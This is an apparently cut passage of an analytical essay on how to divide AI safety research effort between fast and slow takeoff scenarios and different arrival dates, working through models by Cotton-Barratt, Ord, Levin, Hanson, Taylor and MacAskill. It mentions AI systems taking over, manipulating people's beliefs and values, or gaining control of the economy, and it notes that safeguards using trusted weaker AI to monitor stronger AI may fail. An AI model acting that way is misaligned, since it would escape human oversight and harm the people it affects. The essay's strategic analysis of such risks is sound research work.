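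In the direct model, one extra researcher-year on the later problem adds little to the 970 that other people will do anyway. In the growth model, the extra year grows with the field into 33 researcher-years by the deadline, because it brings in some of the people who do the later work. This reduces the soon scenario's tenfold advantage to the threefold difference in work done so far, which is too small to make up for odds of 4.5 to one against it.

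Cotton-Barratt thought the growth model's assumptions were probably unrealistic too. Attention to a problem may level off before AI arrives, or grow because of outside events. He thought the assumptions favoured the later scenario and that the true answer lay somewhere between the two models. He also assumed that work on one problem does nothing to promote work on the other. He called this unrealistic but did not know which way it biased the answer.

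A planner who is unsure which model is right should not average the ratios 3.3 and 0.66. Cotton-Barratt warns against this kind of average in a footnote, because a decision depends on the ratio of the expected values and not on the expected value of the ratio. The average is about 2, which favors soon work, but the invented totals can favor later work. If each model has a 50% chance of being right, soon work is worth (0.33 + 2.2) / 2, or 1.3, and later work is worth (0.10 + 3.3) / 2, or 1.7. Later work is worth more because the totals are much larger if work attracts more work. With these totals, a planner should prefer the later scenario if the growth model has more than about a 17% chance of being right.

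For takeoff speeds, the direct model is probably more accurate than the growth model. The people Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected to join during a slow takeoff would do so because they could see the danger, whether or not anyone had worked on slow takeoff beforehand, so early work would not multiply as it does in the growth model. It could still give them methods and institutions to start from, which would make it worth more than the direct model implies. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of Taylor and MacAskill's note, puts past growth of the effective altruism community, whose members have supplied much of the field's money and staff, at 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, but this doesn't settle which model is better, because we can't tell from the figures how much of the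 growth came from earlier work.

### The fuller version in the appendix

The appendix to the 2015 report applies both models to any two existential risks. It uses absolute probabilities, which include the chance that some other catastrophe comes first and the risk never has to be faced. It adds to both models the small correction for how widely each problem's possible difficulty is spread. It also adds a correction to the growth model for the ratio of the two fields' growth rates, since one problem may attract support more easily than the other. Cotton-Barratt expected that ratio to be close to one as well.

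His warning about the rate of diminishing returns matters more in practice. If the gain from a unit of work falls with the square root of the total instead of in proportion to it, the tenfold difference in future work is worth only a factor of 3.2. The direct model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1.04, which is roughly a tie. The growth model favours the later scenario even more than before, because a 1% increase in a large field is worth more than a 1% increase in a small one. With the median estimates, later work is almost five times as valuable as soon work.

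Neither scenario came out several orders of magnitude ahead of the other, so Cotton-Barratt concluded that an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. Work on the later scenario seemed useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and he thought people should design it with that in mind. He also saw weak support for moving effort towards the soon scenario.

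He had another reason for that last conclusion, which did not depend on the models. People hate looking silly. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of arriving soon and spends twenty years preparing for it will probably seem to have wasted those years, because in hindsight the chance will look practically zero. People also like to work on close, concrete things, which could draw them towards the soon scenario, but he suspected that the fear of embarrassment was stronger. If so, a field would put too little into the unlikely, neglected scenario unless it deliberately corrected for this.

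### Turning neglectedness into a multiplier

Trevor Levin treated neglectedness as a simple weight in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026). He argued that people choosing careers should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, then adjust for how much difference their own work could make at each time. He divided the future into periods that roughly match US presidential terms, so his scenarios are also defined by dates, but by when decisions happen rather than when AI reaches some level of ability.

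Levin used figures for the importance of decisions in each period that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation. Levin counted work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in the two middle periods, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. He multiplied the factors for each period and scaled the results to add up to 100%, which gave his final distribution. The last two columns show the same calculation with multipliers closer to one.

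| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Result | Milder multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 2 | 32% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1/2 | 21% |

The period before 2029 goes from least important to most important in both versions. But the milder multipliers give the four periods fairly similar weights, while Levin's give the first period more than three times the weight of the last.

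Levin's multipliers have a weak basis. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In Multiplier, he called this method crude, said the numbers might be totally wrong, and thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones.

His example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person's work 40% more effective from then through 2036 and make no difference after that. Someone who assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 would see a tie, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% better. If work in each period is weighted by the importance of that period's decisions, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and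 taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With Levin's multipliers, starting immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63, so starting immediately is clearly better.

With the milder multipliers the scores are 75 and 63, and the degree again scores lower. It would score higher only if work before 2029 counted less than 1.2 times as much as work in the next two periods. So the choice of multiplier affects the decision much less than it affects the percentages, at least for someone who accepts the rest of the example.

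### Marginal values and budget shares

Levin's numbers are relative marginal values, so they can only be used to decide where the next unit of work should go, which is the period with the highest figure. His 44% for decisions before 2029 is therefore not the share of the field's effort that should go to preparing for them. Levin came close to treating it as one when he remarked that the field's actual distribution might not be far from the one his numbers imply.

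To turn these figures into a budget, a planner needs to know how quickly they fall as spending rises. Suppose that the multipliers come purely from background effort, with logarithmic returns and 100, 300, 300 and 900 researcher-years of other people's work in the four periods. The gain from an extra unit then varies in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 1/3. A planner with 80 researcher-years or fewer should spend them all on the period before 2029. A planner with 800 should divide them 260, 300, 180 and 60, which is 33%, 38%, 23% and 8%. No budget in this example gives a split of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and as the budget grows further, the shares approach the original 15%, 25%, 20% and 40% because the background effort becomes unimportant.

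Those shares would be right if returns were logarithmic, there were no background effort in any period, and the multipliers described how productive the same amount of work is in each period. For instance, work before 2029 might be three times as productive because people have a clear idea of which companies and techniques matter.

Neglectedness is also easy to count twice. If the planner with 800 researcher-years used Levin's adjusted weights and also entered the background effort of 100, 300, 300 and 900, the period before 2029 would receive 650 researcher-years instead of 260. Both the multiplier and the success function would have adjusted for the lack of other people's work.

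The framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness avoids this by definition. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem, tractability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more unit brings about. Multiplying the three gives the value of one more unit. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that this holds whatever the curve of returns looks like, so the formula alone can't be used to predict how work will pay off in future. Cotton-Barratt gets logarithmic returns by further assuming that importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow.

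If "tractability" means the value of the next unit of work, it already reflects how crowded the problem is, and multiplying it by neglectedness counts crowding twice. In March 2025, Levin argued in a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (tlevin 2023, *tlevin's Quick takes*) that neglectedness is only a rough guide to tractability. He said a crowded field can still contain excellent opportunities because resources may have gone into poor solutions, and he thought it was usually better to look at those opportunities directly. In his replies, he accepted that it was still relevant to ask whether somebody else would solve the problem anyway.

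In the same discussion, David Moss distinguished judging a broad cause from judging a specific action. Someone who knows only that malaria is a big and solvable problem still needs to ask whether others are already providing all the resources required. Someone who estimates how much an extra batch of bed nets would help, given the nets others supply, has already accounted for those resources. Likewise, a planner who multiplies rough estimates for whole scenarios needs a term for background effort, but one who directly estimates what a particular project would add in a fast takeoff should not apply a further bonus for neglectedness.

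### Reasons for a premium on early arrival

Greenblatt and Ord have disagreed about how much weight early arrival should get. Ord, like Levin, thinks plans should allow for a wide range of arrival dates. His median for AI able to transform civilisation is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about the chance that AI comes early, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have moved from hedging against that chance to betting on it.

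Greenblatt accepted much of this but still thought that most people, weighted by the quality of their work, should focus on short timelines. Neglectedness was one of his reasons. He also argued that it is easier to aim work at an early arrival of AI, because less will have changed by then, and that people think better about things that are near and concrete. He thought early arrival was riskier and that most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds, though he noted that this depends on his views about risk and about which work is best. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late.

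His point about risk overlaps with neglectedness. With an exponential success function, the gain from one more researcher-year is k times the remaining chance of failure, so it is twice as large in a scenario with twice the remaining risk and the same k. But when k is the same, one scenario can be riskier only because it has had less work, which neglectedness already covers. If early arrival is riskier because the problem is harder to solve in the time available, k is lower, and an extra researcher-year may achieve less there.

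Ord argues for projects that take years to produce results, using examples from his own circle. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord almost didn't write his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he thought AI might arrive too soon. Ord picked these examples because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how a typical new organisation or field turns out, but they do show the kind of compounding that the growth model assumes.

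Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving by then, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

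He mentions that early work is also more neglected, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Levin's multiplier gives an idea of the size of the effect. If worlds where AI arrives within five years count three times as much as the others, they make up 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The book then keeps 0.8 / 1.4 = 57% of its value instead of 80%. To match a project that finishes in time whether or not AI arrives within five years, the book would have to be 1.75 times as good, compared with 1.25 times without the multiplier.

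Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If that is the book's deadline, the book keeps only half its value on probability alone, and a quarter with the threefold multiplier. It would then have to be four times as good as the quicker project to be worth as much. Some of the gap between the two men comes from their different milestones, because a book might still influence important decisions after AI has automated AI research. But on these figures they could agree about leverage and still give different advice, because they put different probabilities on early arrival.

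### Is there any reason to start early without a sudden takeoff?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expected more people to work on AI risk once its dangers are visible, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cotton-Barratt and Ord. In 2017 he argued that without a sudden local takeoff, outsiders had little reason to work on AI risk yet.

Hanson used "foom", or sudden local takeoff, to mean that a small team's AI finds ways to improve itself and, within hours to months, becomes more capable than the rest of the world put together. This is narrower than fast takeoff, which could involve many companies and countries advancing together. He argued that in most other cases, builders of powerful systems have good reasons to keep control of them because the builders bear much of the loss from failure. Law, competition, social norms and politics deal with the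 remaining harm, as they do when a firm misbehaves. All of these protections fail only if one system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, and the only safeguard is then a safe initial design. If foom is unlikely, the value of working on AI risk today is correspondingly low.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson gave two general reasons for waiting: people will know more about the problem later, and resources saved now will have grown by then. Early work is justified only if something makes the present an unusually good time to act. Foom would do so, because it could happen at any moment without warning. If AI were certain to arrive in one jump, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance each year would be about 0.5%, which Hanson thought was high enough to call for action. If progress comes in many small steps instead, AI will take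 roughly as long as expected, and people will see it coming.

The other models divide a given budget, while Hanson asks whether to spend it yet. He argues that one more researcher-year today, whatever it is spent on, is worth less than the same resources later. For someone who has already committed their money or career to AI safety and cannot save it for later, his premises still support Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to work on fast takeoff. When someone put a version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument to him, Hanson replied that speed mattered less than whether there would be enough warning and whether resources could move quickly enough. A rapid takeoff that everyone saw coming could attract much more background effort than a gradual one that nobody recognised as dangerous.

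Hanson's argument depends heavily on when AI will arrive. In the AI Impacts interview, he compared work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field to study nuclear war. He said it made sense to start a field only if the time needed to build it roughly matched the time until it was needed. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, possibly several. But Ord's median of 2038 is only twelve years away, and AI governance took about ten years to grow from an idea into a field with hundreds of practitioners. On that forecast, Hanson's test favours starting now, whatever the speed of takeoff.

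Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, gave four reasons for urgency that do not require a foom. Property rights may not protect humans from much more capable AI systems, even if many such systems share power. Safe AI will probably be more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are unsafe, safe ones may never catch up. AI could also take control of the economy over a period that is long for machines but leaves people little time to respond. And superintelligent systems may be able to manipulate people's beliefs and values even if everyone's property remains secure.

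These are mostly reasons to expect the later response Hanson relies on to be too weak or too late. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the relevant background effort in a slow takeoff would be smaller than the number of people involved would suggest, because much of their work would come after unsafe systems had spread. This raises the value of extra work for a slow takeoff, but it doesn't by itself show that a researcher-year now is worth more than one in ten years, when people can study real examples of the systems. Dai thought that the safest approaches might require answers to hard philosophical questions, which could take a century even if people started immediately. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and thought that a few people watching for signs of trouble would be enough for now.

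Dai's most direct answer to the case for waiting was that the field was short of skilled people more than money. A researcher who does something else today doesn't cause an extra researcher to appear later. A funder can save money, but the savings will join a larger pool of funding, and it may be just as hard then to turn money into qualified researchers. Saving makes sense only if money can later buy useful work at close to today's price.

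In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Tobias Baumann expected others to do a great deal of technical safety work anyway if takeoff is slow, if AI is a long way off, or if advanced AI resembles an economy of many specialised systems more than a single agent. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he compared the possible scale of this work to that of climate change efforts. He thought customers or regulators would force companies to make their systems safe, and that a shock comparable to the Soviet launch of Sputnik could bring in more money.

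Baumann himself leaned towards a slow takeoff and a distant arrival. In that case, he thought, a small community would add relatively little through technical work and might do better by working on policy or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord responded to the abundance of later work by preparing for a different scenario, whereas Baumann kept the scenario and changed the type of work. His approach makes sense for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is too unlikely to be worth preparing for.

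Baumann allowed for two exceptions, both about how a model measures background effort. Some safety techniques may stop working once AI systems become capable enough, so much of what companies do in a slow takeoff would not help with the most dangerous systems. And some questions may stay neglected however many people join the field. Baumann mainly wanted to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, and he expected few others to work on that in any scenario.

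The running example has ten times as much background effort in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, but the ratio for a single neglected question could be very different. If companies ignore the question and other people put five researcher-years into it in either scenario, the question is equally neglected in both. Slow takeoff is three times as likely as fast takeoff, so with logarithmic returns an extra researcher-year on that question is worth three times as much in the slow scenario.

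## Is avoiding an AI takeover worth the same in every scenario?

The running example has so far treated success as equally valuable in a fast and a slow takeoff, so the value term v_i has not affected the split. But people could avoid an AI takeover and still end up with a poor future, for example because a small group used AI to seize power or a war over AI ruined much of civilisation. If such outcomes are more likely after one kind of takeoff, preventing an AI takeover is worth less in that scenario, which should then get less weight than it would based on its probability alone.

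In Forethought's January 2026 note, Taylor and MacAskill tried to quantify this difference across their three dates for fully automated AI research, 2027, 2035 and 2045. They thought people who argue for preparing for early arrival had mostly looked at how far extra work could lower the risk of takeover, and had neglected how good the future would be if takeover were avoided.

### Two kinds of impact

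Taylor and MacAskill measure the future on a scale from 0, its value if AI takes over, to 1, the best achievable future. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The expected value of the whole future is then P × K, the area of a rectangle with sides P and K. Work can lengthen either side. If extra work raises P from P_b to P_x and K from K_b to K_x, the gain is

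(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term, takeover impact, is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. The second term, trajectory impact, is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing AI-enabled coups would count towards trajectory impact, as would helping society tell true claims from false ones. The formula assumes that nobody can affect how good the future is after a takeover.

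Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.27. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. Raising K by 0.01 adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, about three times as much, though it may be much harder to do.

For work against takeover, the weight v_i in the allocation formula is K, and the success function is P, the chance of avoiding takeover. For work that would make a future without takeover better, effort raises K, and the weight is P. A planner who funds both kinds of work therefore needs two sets of weights.

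The rectangle is a version of a model that Forethought uses elsewhere. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* multiplies Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, also from Forethought, suggests that Surviving may be closer to its ceiling. It cites Ord's estimate of a 16% total existential risk this century, which would put Surviving at 84%. Removing every existential risk would then raise the expected value of the future by at most 19%. If Flourishing were 0.3, raising it to 1 would more than triple the expected value. These ceilings limit the total gain but don't show how much one more researcher-year would achieve. The general model would also count an engineered pandemic that killed everyone as a failure of Surviving,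 whereas Taylor and MacAskill single out AI takeover and count the pandemic as a reduction in K.

### The estimate

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then split the chance of reaching such a future into four factors, each conditional on no AI takeover and on success in the factors before it:

1. Over the next century, no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
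2. No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
3. Enough people with influence have values that would lead to a near-best future if they reflected on them well.
4. People do reflect well and manage to bargain with those who hold other values. They could fail by fixing their values too early, by suppressing important ideas, or by making threats.

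A fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future if all of this goes well. They set it to 1 in every scenario because they had no strong opinion on how it varies.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
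| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. A last factor of 36% instead of 40% would give 0.14, so either the 40% or the 0.14 may be left over from an earlier draft. The error exaggerates how much better 2035 is than 2045 in Taylor's estimates. Her published ratio is 1.93, but her factors give 1.75. Recalculating MacAskill's ratio raises it slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. The order of the scenarios stays the same, and 2035 is still the best for both authors.

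As published, avoiding takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. The unrounded products give 1.31 and 1.56. This comparison does not use the doubtful figure.

MacAskill's estimates are about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about whether anyone with good enough values will have influence. This doesn't change how a planner divides work against takeover, since a factor common to all scenarios cancels out, but it does affect the choice between the two kinds of impact. Using the figures for 2035, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth as much as 0.27 points of K multiplied by P on Taylor's estimate and 0.068 points on MacAskill's.

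Raising K by one point adds the same amount whichever author is right, so improving the future looks about four times as attractive, relative to preventing takeover, on MacAskill's figures as on Taylor's.

### Why a later arrival could be better or worse

Taylor and MacAskill expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. Institutions would then have more warning of each problem and could use AI systems still under human control to understand and respond to it. Taylor and MacAskill think this helps most with dangers that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics and wars, and less with subtler ones, such as AI gradually corrupting people's values. A later arrival would also allow eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as philosophy and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good collective results. Governments and companies would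 have had time to get used to AI at roughly its present level. That could bring better decisions and stronger defences against disease, or more misinformation and more people able to make bioweapons. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect the benefits to be larger.

They are pessimistic about late arrival mainly because authoritarian states, above all China, would probably have more influence by then. Western companies now lead in AI, and the United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips. Chinese companies could overtake them with time, and the country could learn to make such chips itself. China may also have an advantage if a later takeoff depends on building chip factories quickly.

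Taylor's first factor shows how much this matters. It uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining one if AI arrives by 2027, and the United States an 85% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China has the advantage and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045 she gives China 50% and the United States 35%, but lowers the American risk to 7% because takeoff would be slower and the world better prepared. The total comes to about 27%. (That leaves 73%, slightly below the 75% she lists.)

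If China's and America's chances stayed at their 2027 levels, the same calculation would give 87% for 2035 and 89% for 2045, making the latest arrival look safest from concentration of power. The shift of power towards China therefore cancels the whole benefit of a slower takeoff in this factor, and the note gives only a short argument for expecting a shift that large.

A late arrival is also worse because it exposes the world to danger for longer. AI may raise the yearly risk of pandemics or great-power war until superintelligence brings better defences or a stable settlement between countries. The effect is small. MacAskill's estimate of the chance of avoiding other catastrophes falls by only three percentage points between 2027 and 2045.

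### How solid the ratio is

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the factors with the least support, the estimates of people's values and of how well they reflect. The first two factors alone would make the future only 4% better in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about reflection.

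The ratio also depends on treating every future that falls short of near-best as worth almost nothing. If any other future without an AI takeover is instead worth half as much as a near-best one, Taylor's K becomes 0.605 for 2027 and 0.635 for 2035, a ratio of 1.05, and MacAskill's ratio falls to 1.02. These figures ignore the few per cent of cases that end in extinction. Someone who thinks a free, prosperous but unambitious civilisation would be a large success can therefore leave v_i out of the calculation with little effect on the result.

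Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would be justified if likely futures fell into two distinct groups by value. It argues that they don't, because people can also influence the long-term future in other ways.

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They first expected the future to be better if AI arrived late, because a world in which it arrives by 2027 seemed chaotic, but changed their minds after working through the chance of a Chinese advantage. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made the earliest arrival look best. The range from 1.29 to 1.54 is the gap between the estimates of two people who worked together, not a margin of error, and the true ratio could be below one. They considered the figures less important than the conceptual point that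 the comparison should include the value of the future without takeover.

### Which scenario to aim at

Given this ratio, a person who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives by 2035 has higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately could do this, partly because early arrival is more neglected.

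Funders probably have less leverage if AI arrives by 2027 than if it arrives around 2035. In the earlier case, the shortage will probably be of skilled people, and new projects seem unlikely to make good use of tens of billions of dollars in so little time. By 2035 there would be time to build organisations and train staff. A slower takeoff might also give funders a period in which they could pay for AI researchers that humans still control. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without recruiting anyone. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to plan for arrival dates closer to 2035. These judgements are about leverage and don't yet account for how likely each scenario is.

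For work that improves the future without takeover, the authors tentatively recommend aiming at later dates such as 2045. The value of this work is weighted by P, the chance of avoiding takeover, which they expect to rise with time as safety research grows and knowledge accumulates. They also think a fast takeoff makes takeover more likely, because the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and these safeguards work less well if abilities jump. However, AI that arrives early would probably build on today's methods, which may be unusually safe. Today's AI learns first from human writing and so picks up a good understanding of human values, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games.

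They could not decide whether extra work would raise K by more or by less if AI arrives late. People would understand the problems better and have more resources by then. But those who care about AI safety currently work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own table. K is a product, so progress on one factor is worth more where the other factors are high. On Taylor's figures, lowering the risk of extreme concentration of power by one percentage point raises K by 0.34 points in 2035 and 0.21 points in 2045. On MacAskill's, it raises K by 0.079 and 0.052 points. The same progress therefore raises K at least one and a half times as much in 2035. A higher chance of avoiding takeover, P, could make up for this only if P were at least one and a half times as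 high in 2045, which is impossible if it is already above two thirds in 2035. In that case, people working to prevent coups would do better to aim at 2035, unless they expect to achieve considerably more in the 2045 scenario.

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* includes the value of the future among nine considerations but gives none of them a number. Like Taylor and MacAskill, he thinks later dates deserve more focus because they leave more time to prepare, but less because autocratic leadership in AI is more likely by then. He also thinks the best dates to focus on depend on how likely catastrophe is overall. If it is unlikely, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually early arrivals. If it is very likely, the worlds that survive may mostly be ones where AI arrives late, so work that helps in those worlds may count for more. He finds the reasons for early dates slightly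 stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, that would be early 2029.

Levin's weights in Multiplier have no separate term for the value of a future without takeover. If work before 2029 is three times as effective as work in the following years, but success is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times less, the multiplier falls from 3 to between 1.9 and 2.3. That is close to the milder multiplier of 2, which gave the period before 2029 a weight of 32% instead of 44%. However, this correction might double-count some of the difference in value. Levin includes choices about how to use AI to improve civilisation among the important decisions, so the figures for decision importance that he took from Greenblatt may already account for part of it.

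### The value term in the running example

With logarithmic returns, the first researcher-year is worth 3.3 times as much in the fast scenario as in the slow one. If avoiding takeover is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much after a slow takeoff as after a fast one, that ratio falls to between 2.6 and 2.2.

| Value of success, slow relative to fast | Advantage of the first researcher-year on fast takeoff | Budget below which everything goes to fast takeoff | Split of the 600 (fast / slow) |
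|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 233 | 325 / 275 |
| 1.29 | 2.6 | 158 | 249 / 351 |
| 1.54 | 2.2 | 116 | 202 / 398 |

The fast scenario still gets the first part of the budget, but slow takeoff now receives most of the 600 researcher-years.

This calculation applies an estimate about arrival dates to a split by takeoff speed. Some of Taylor and MacAskill's reasons, such as the extra warning and the use of controlled AI labour, apply directly to speed, but others depend on the date AI arrives. A slow takeoff that began in 2027 would start with Western companies in the lead and without the eight extra years of research that a 2035 arrival allows. Late arrival also may not come with a slow takeoff, as Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects.

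The borrowed ratio may also understate the effect of speed, because each date mixes fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that takeoff is fast in 40% of early arrivals and 10% of late ones, and that speed is the only reason K differs between Taylor's 2027 and 2035. Her values of 0.21 and 0.27 then imply that avoiding takeover is worth about 0.09 after a fast takeoff and 0.29 after a slow one, more than three times as much. The first researcher-year would then be about equally valuable in either scenario. The same calculation with MacAskill's figures gives a slightly negative value for a fast takeoff, which makes no sense on a scale where takeover itself is 0, so on these proportions speed alone cannot explain his estimates.

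## What if a little effort achieves almost nothing?

Changing the value of success changes a scenario's weight but not the shape of its returns. In every success function so far except the linear one, the first researcher-year in a scenario is the most productive. But a team that has worked out half of a method for controlling a dangerous AI system may have nothing that anyone can use. On such problems, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, and flattens out when success is almost certain.

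The usual formula for this is the logistic function,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − m) / s)),

where z is total effort, m is the effort at which success is as likely as failure, and s is the spread, which determines how gradually the chance rises around that point.

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, nobody else will work on either, and both have m = 500 and s = 50. A planner with 600 researcher-years who puts them all into one scenario has an 88% chance of success there and almost none in the other, or 44% overall. If the planner instead puts 300 into each, the chance of success is less than 2% in either scenario, and so less than 2% overall.

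The even split still satisfies the rule of equal marginal value, because the two scenarios are identical. But it is the worst possible division, and moving a researcher-year in either direction would improve it.

A larger budget can favor an even split. With 1,000 researcher-years, every division gives an overall 50% chance of success. With 1,200, an even split gives 88% and concentration only 50%, because the first 600 very probably solve the problem and the second 600 add almost nothing. Concentration is best when the budget is too small to get both scenarios past the steep part of the curve.

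This planner also knows a lot about how hard the problem is, since the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% between about 390 and 610 researcher-years. A planner who knew only that the difficulty lay somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years would again have logarithmic returns. For that planner, putting 300 researcher-years into each scenario gives an overall chance of success of 37%, compared with 22% for putting all 600 into one.

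### Two scales for the same curve

Under the logistic function, every s units of effort multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this way of thinking familiar to people working on AI risk.

In the dialogue, a security expert refuses to advise a careless company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to zero. She says that if the project had a 15% chance, looking for ways to raise it to 30% or 80% could make a lot of sense. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

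The gain from one more researcher-year on a logistic curve is S × (1 − S) / s, where S is the chance of success without it. The gain is largest when S is 50%, and about 25 times smaller when S is 1%. A scenario's existing chance of success therefore strongly affects the split, though it had no effect of its own on the earlier splits.

Every additional 900 researcher-years of safety research might triple the odds of success, which would make the probability of success logistic in effort. Or every tenfold increase in researcher-years might triple the odds, which would make the probability logistic in the logarithm of effort.

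Both fit the same starting point in the running example. With the logarithmic function, background effort alone gave a 25% chance of success in a fast takeoff, with 100 researcher-years, and 50% in a slow one, with 1,000. The odds of success therefore triple, from 1:3 to 1:1, whether one describes the gap in effort as 900 researcher-years or as a factor of ten.

The next researcher-year is worth very different amounts on the two scales. If the curve is logistic in effort, the spread is the same in both scenarios and cancels out. The comparison is then between

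0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047 for fast takeoff and 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.188 for slow takeoff,

so slow takeoff wins by 4 to 1. It is more likely, and it is also at the steepest point of its curve. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of effort, each figure has to be divided by the work already in place, because one researcher-year is a 1% increase on 100 and a 0.1% increase on 1,000. Fast takeoff then wins by 2.5 to 1.

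| | Logistic in effort | Logistic in the logarithm of effort |
|---|---|---|
| What triples the odds of success | 900 more researcher-years | Ten times as many researcher-years |
| Chance of success with 1,900 researcher-years | 75% | 58% |
| Best use of the next researcher-year | Slow takeoff, by 4 to 1 | Fast takeoff, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Best split of the 600 (fast / slow) | 0 / 600 | 312 / 288 |
| Overall chance of success with that split | 56.9% | 49.7% |

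The reader who questioned Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for fast takeoff had linked to a picture of an S-shaped curve. Cotton-Barratt thought the picture was plausible if the horizontal axis was logarithmic, but in that case an extra unit of work probably achieves more towards the left of the curve than in the middle. He could imagine someone having good grounds for such a curve on a linear scale, but only if they understood very well what the problem is and were justifiably confident in that understanding.

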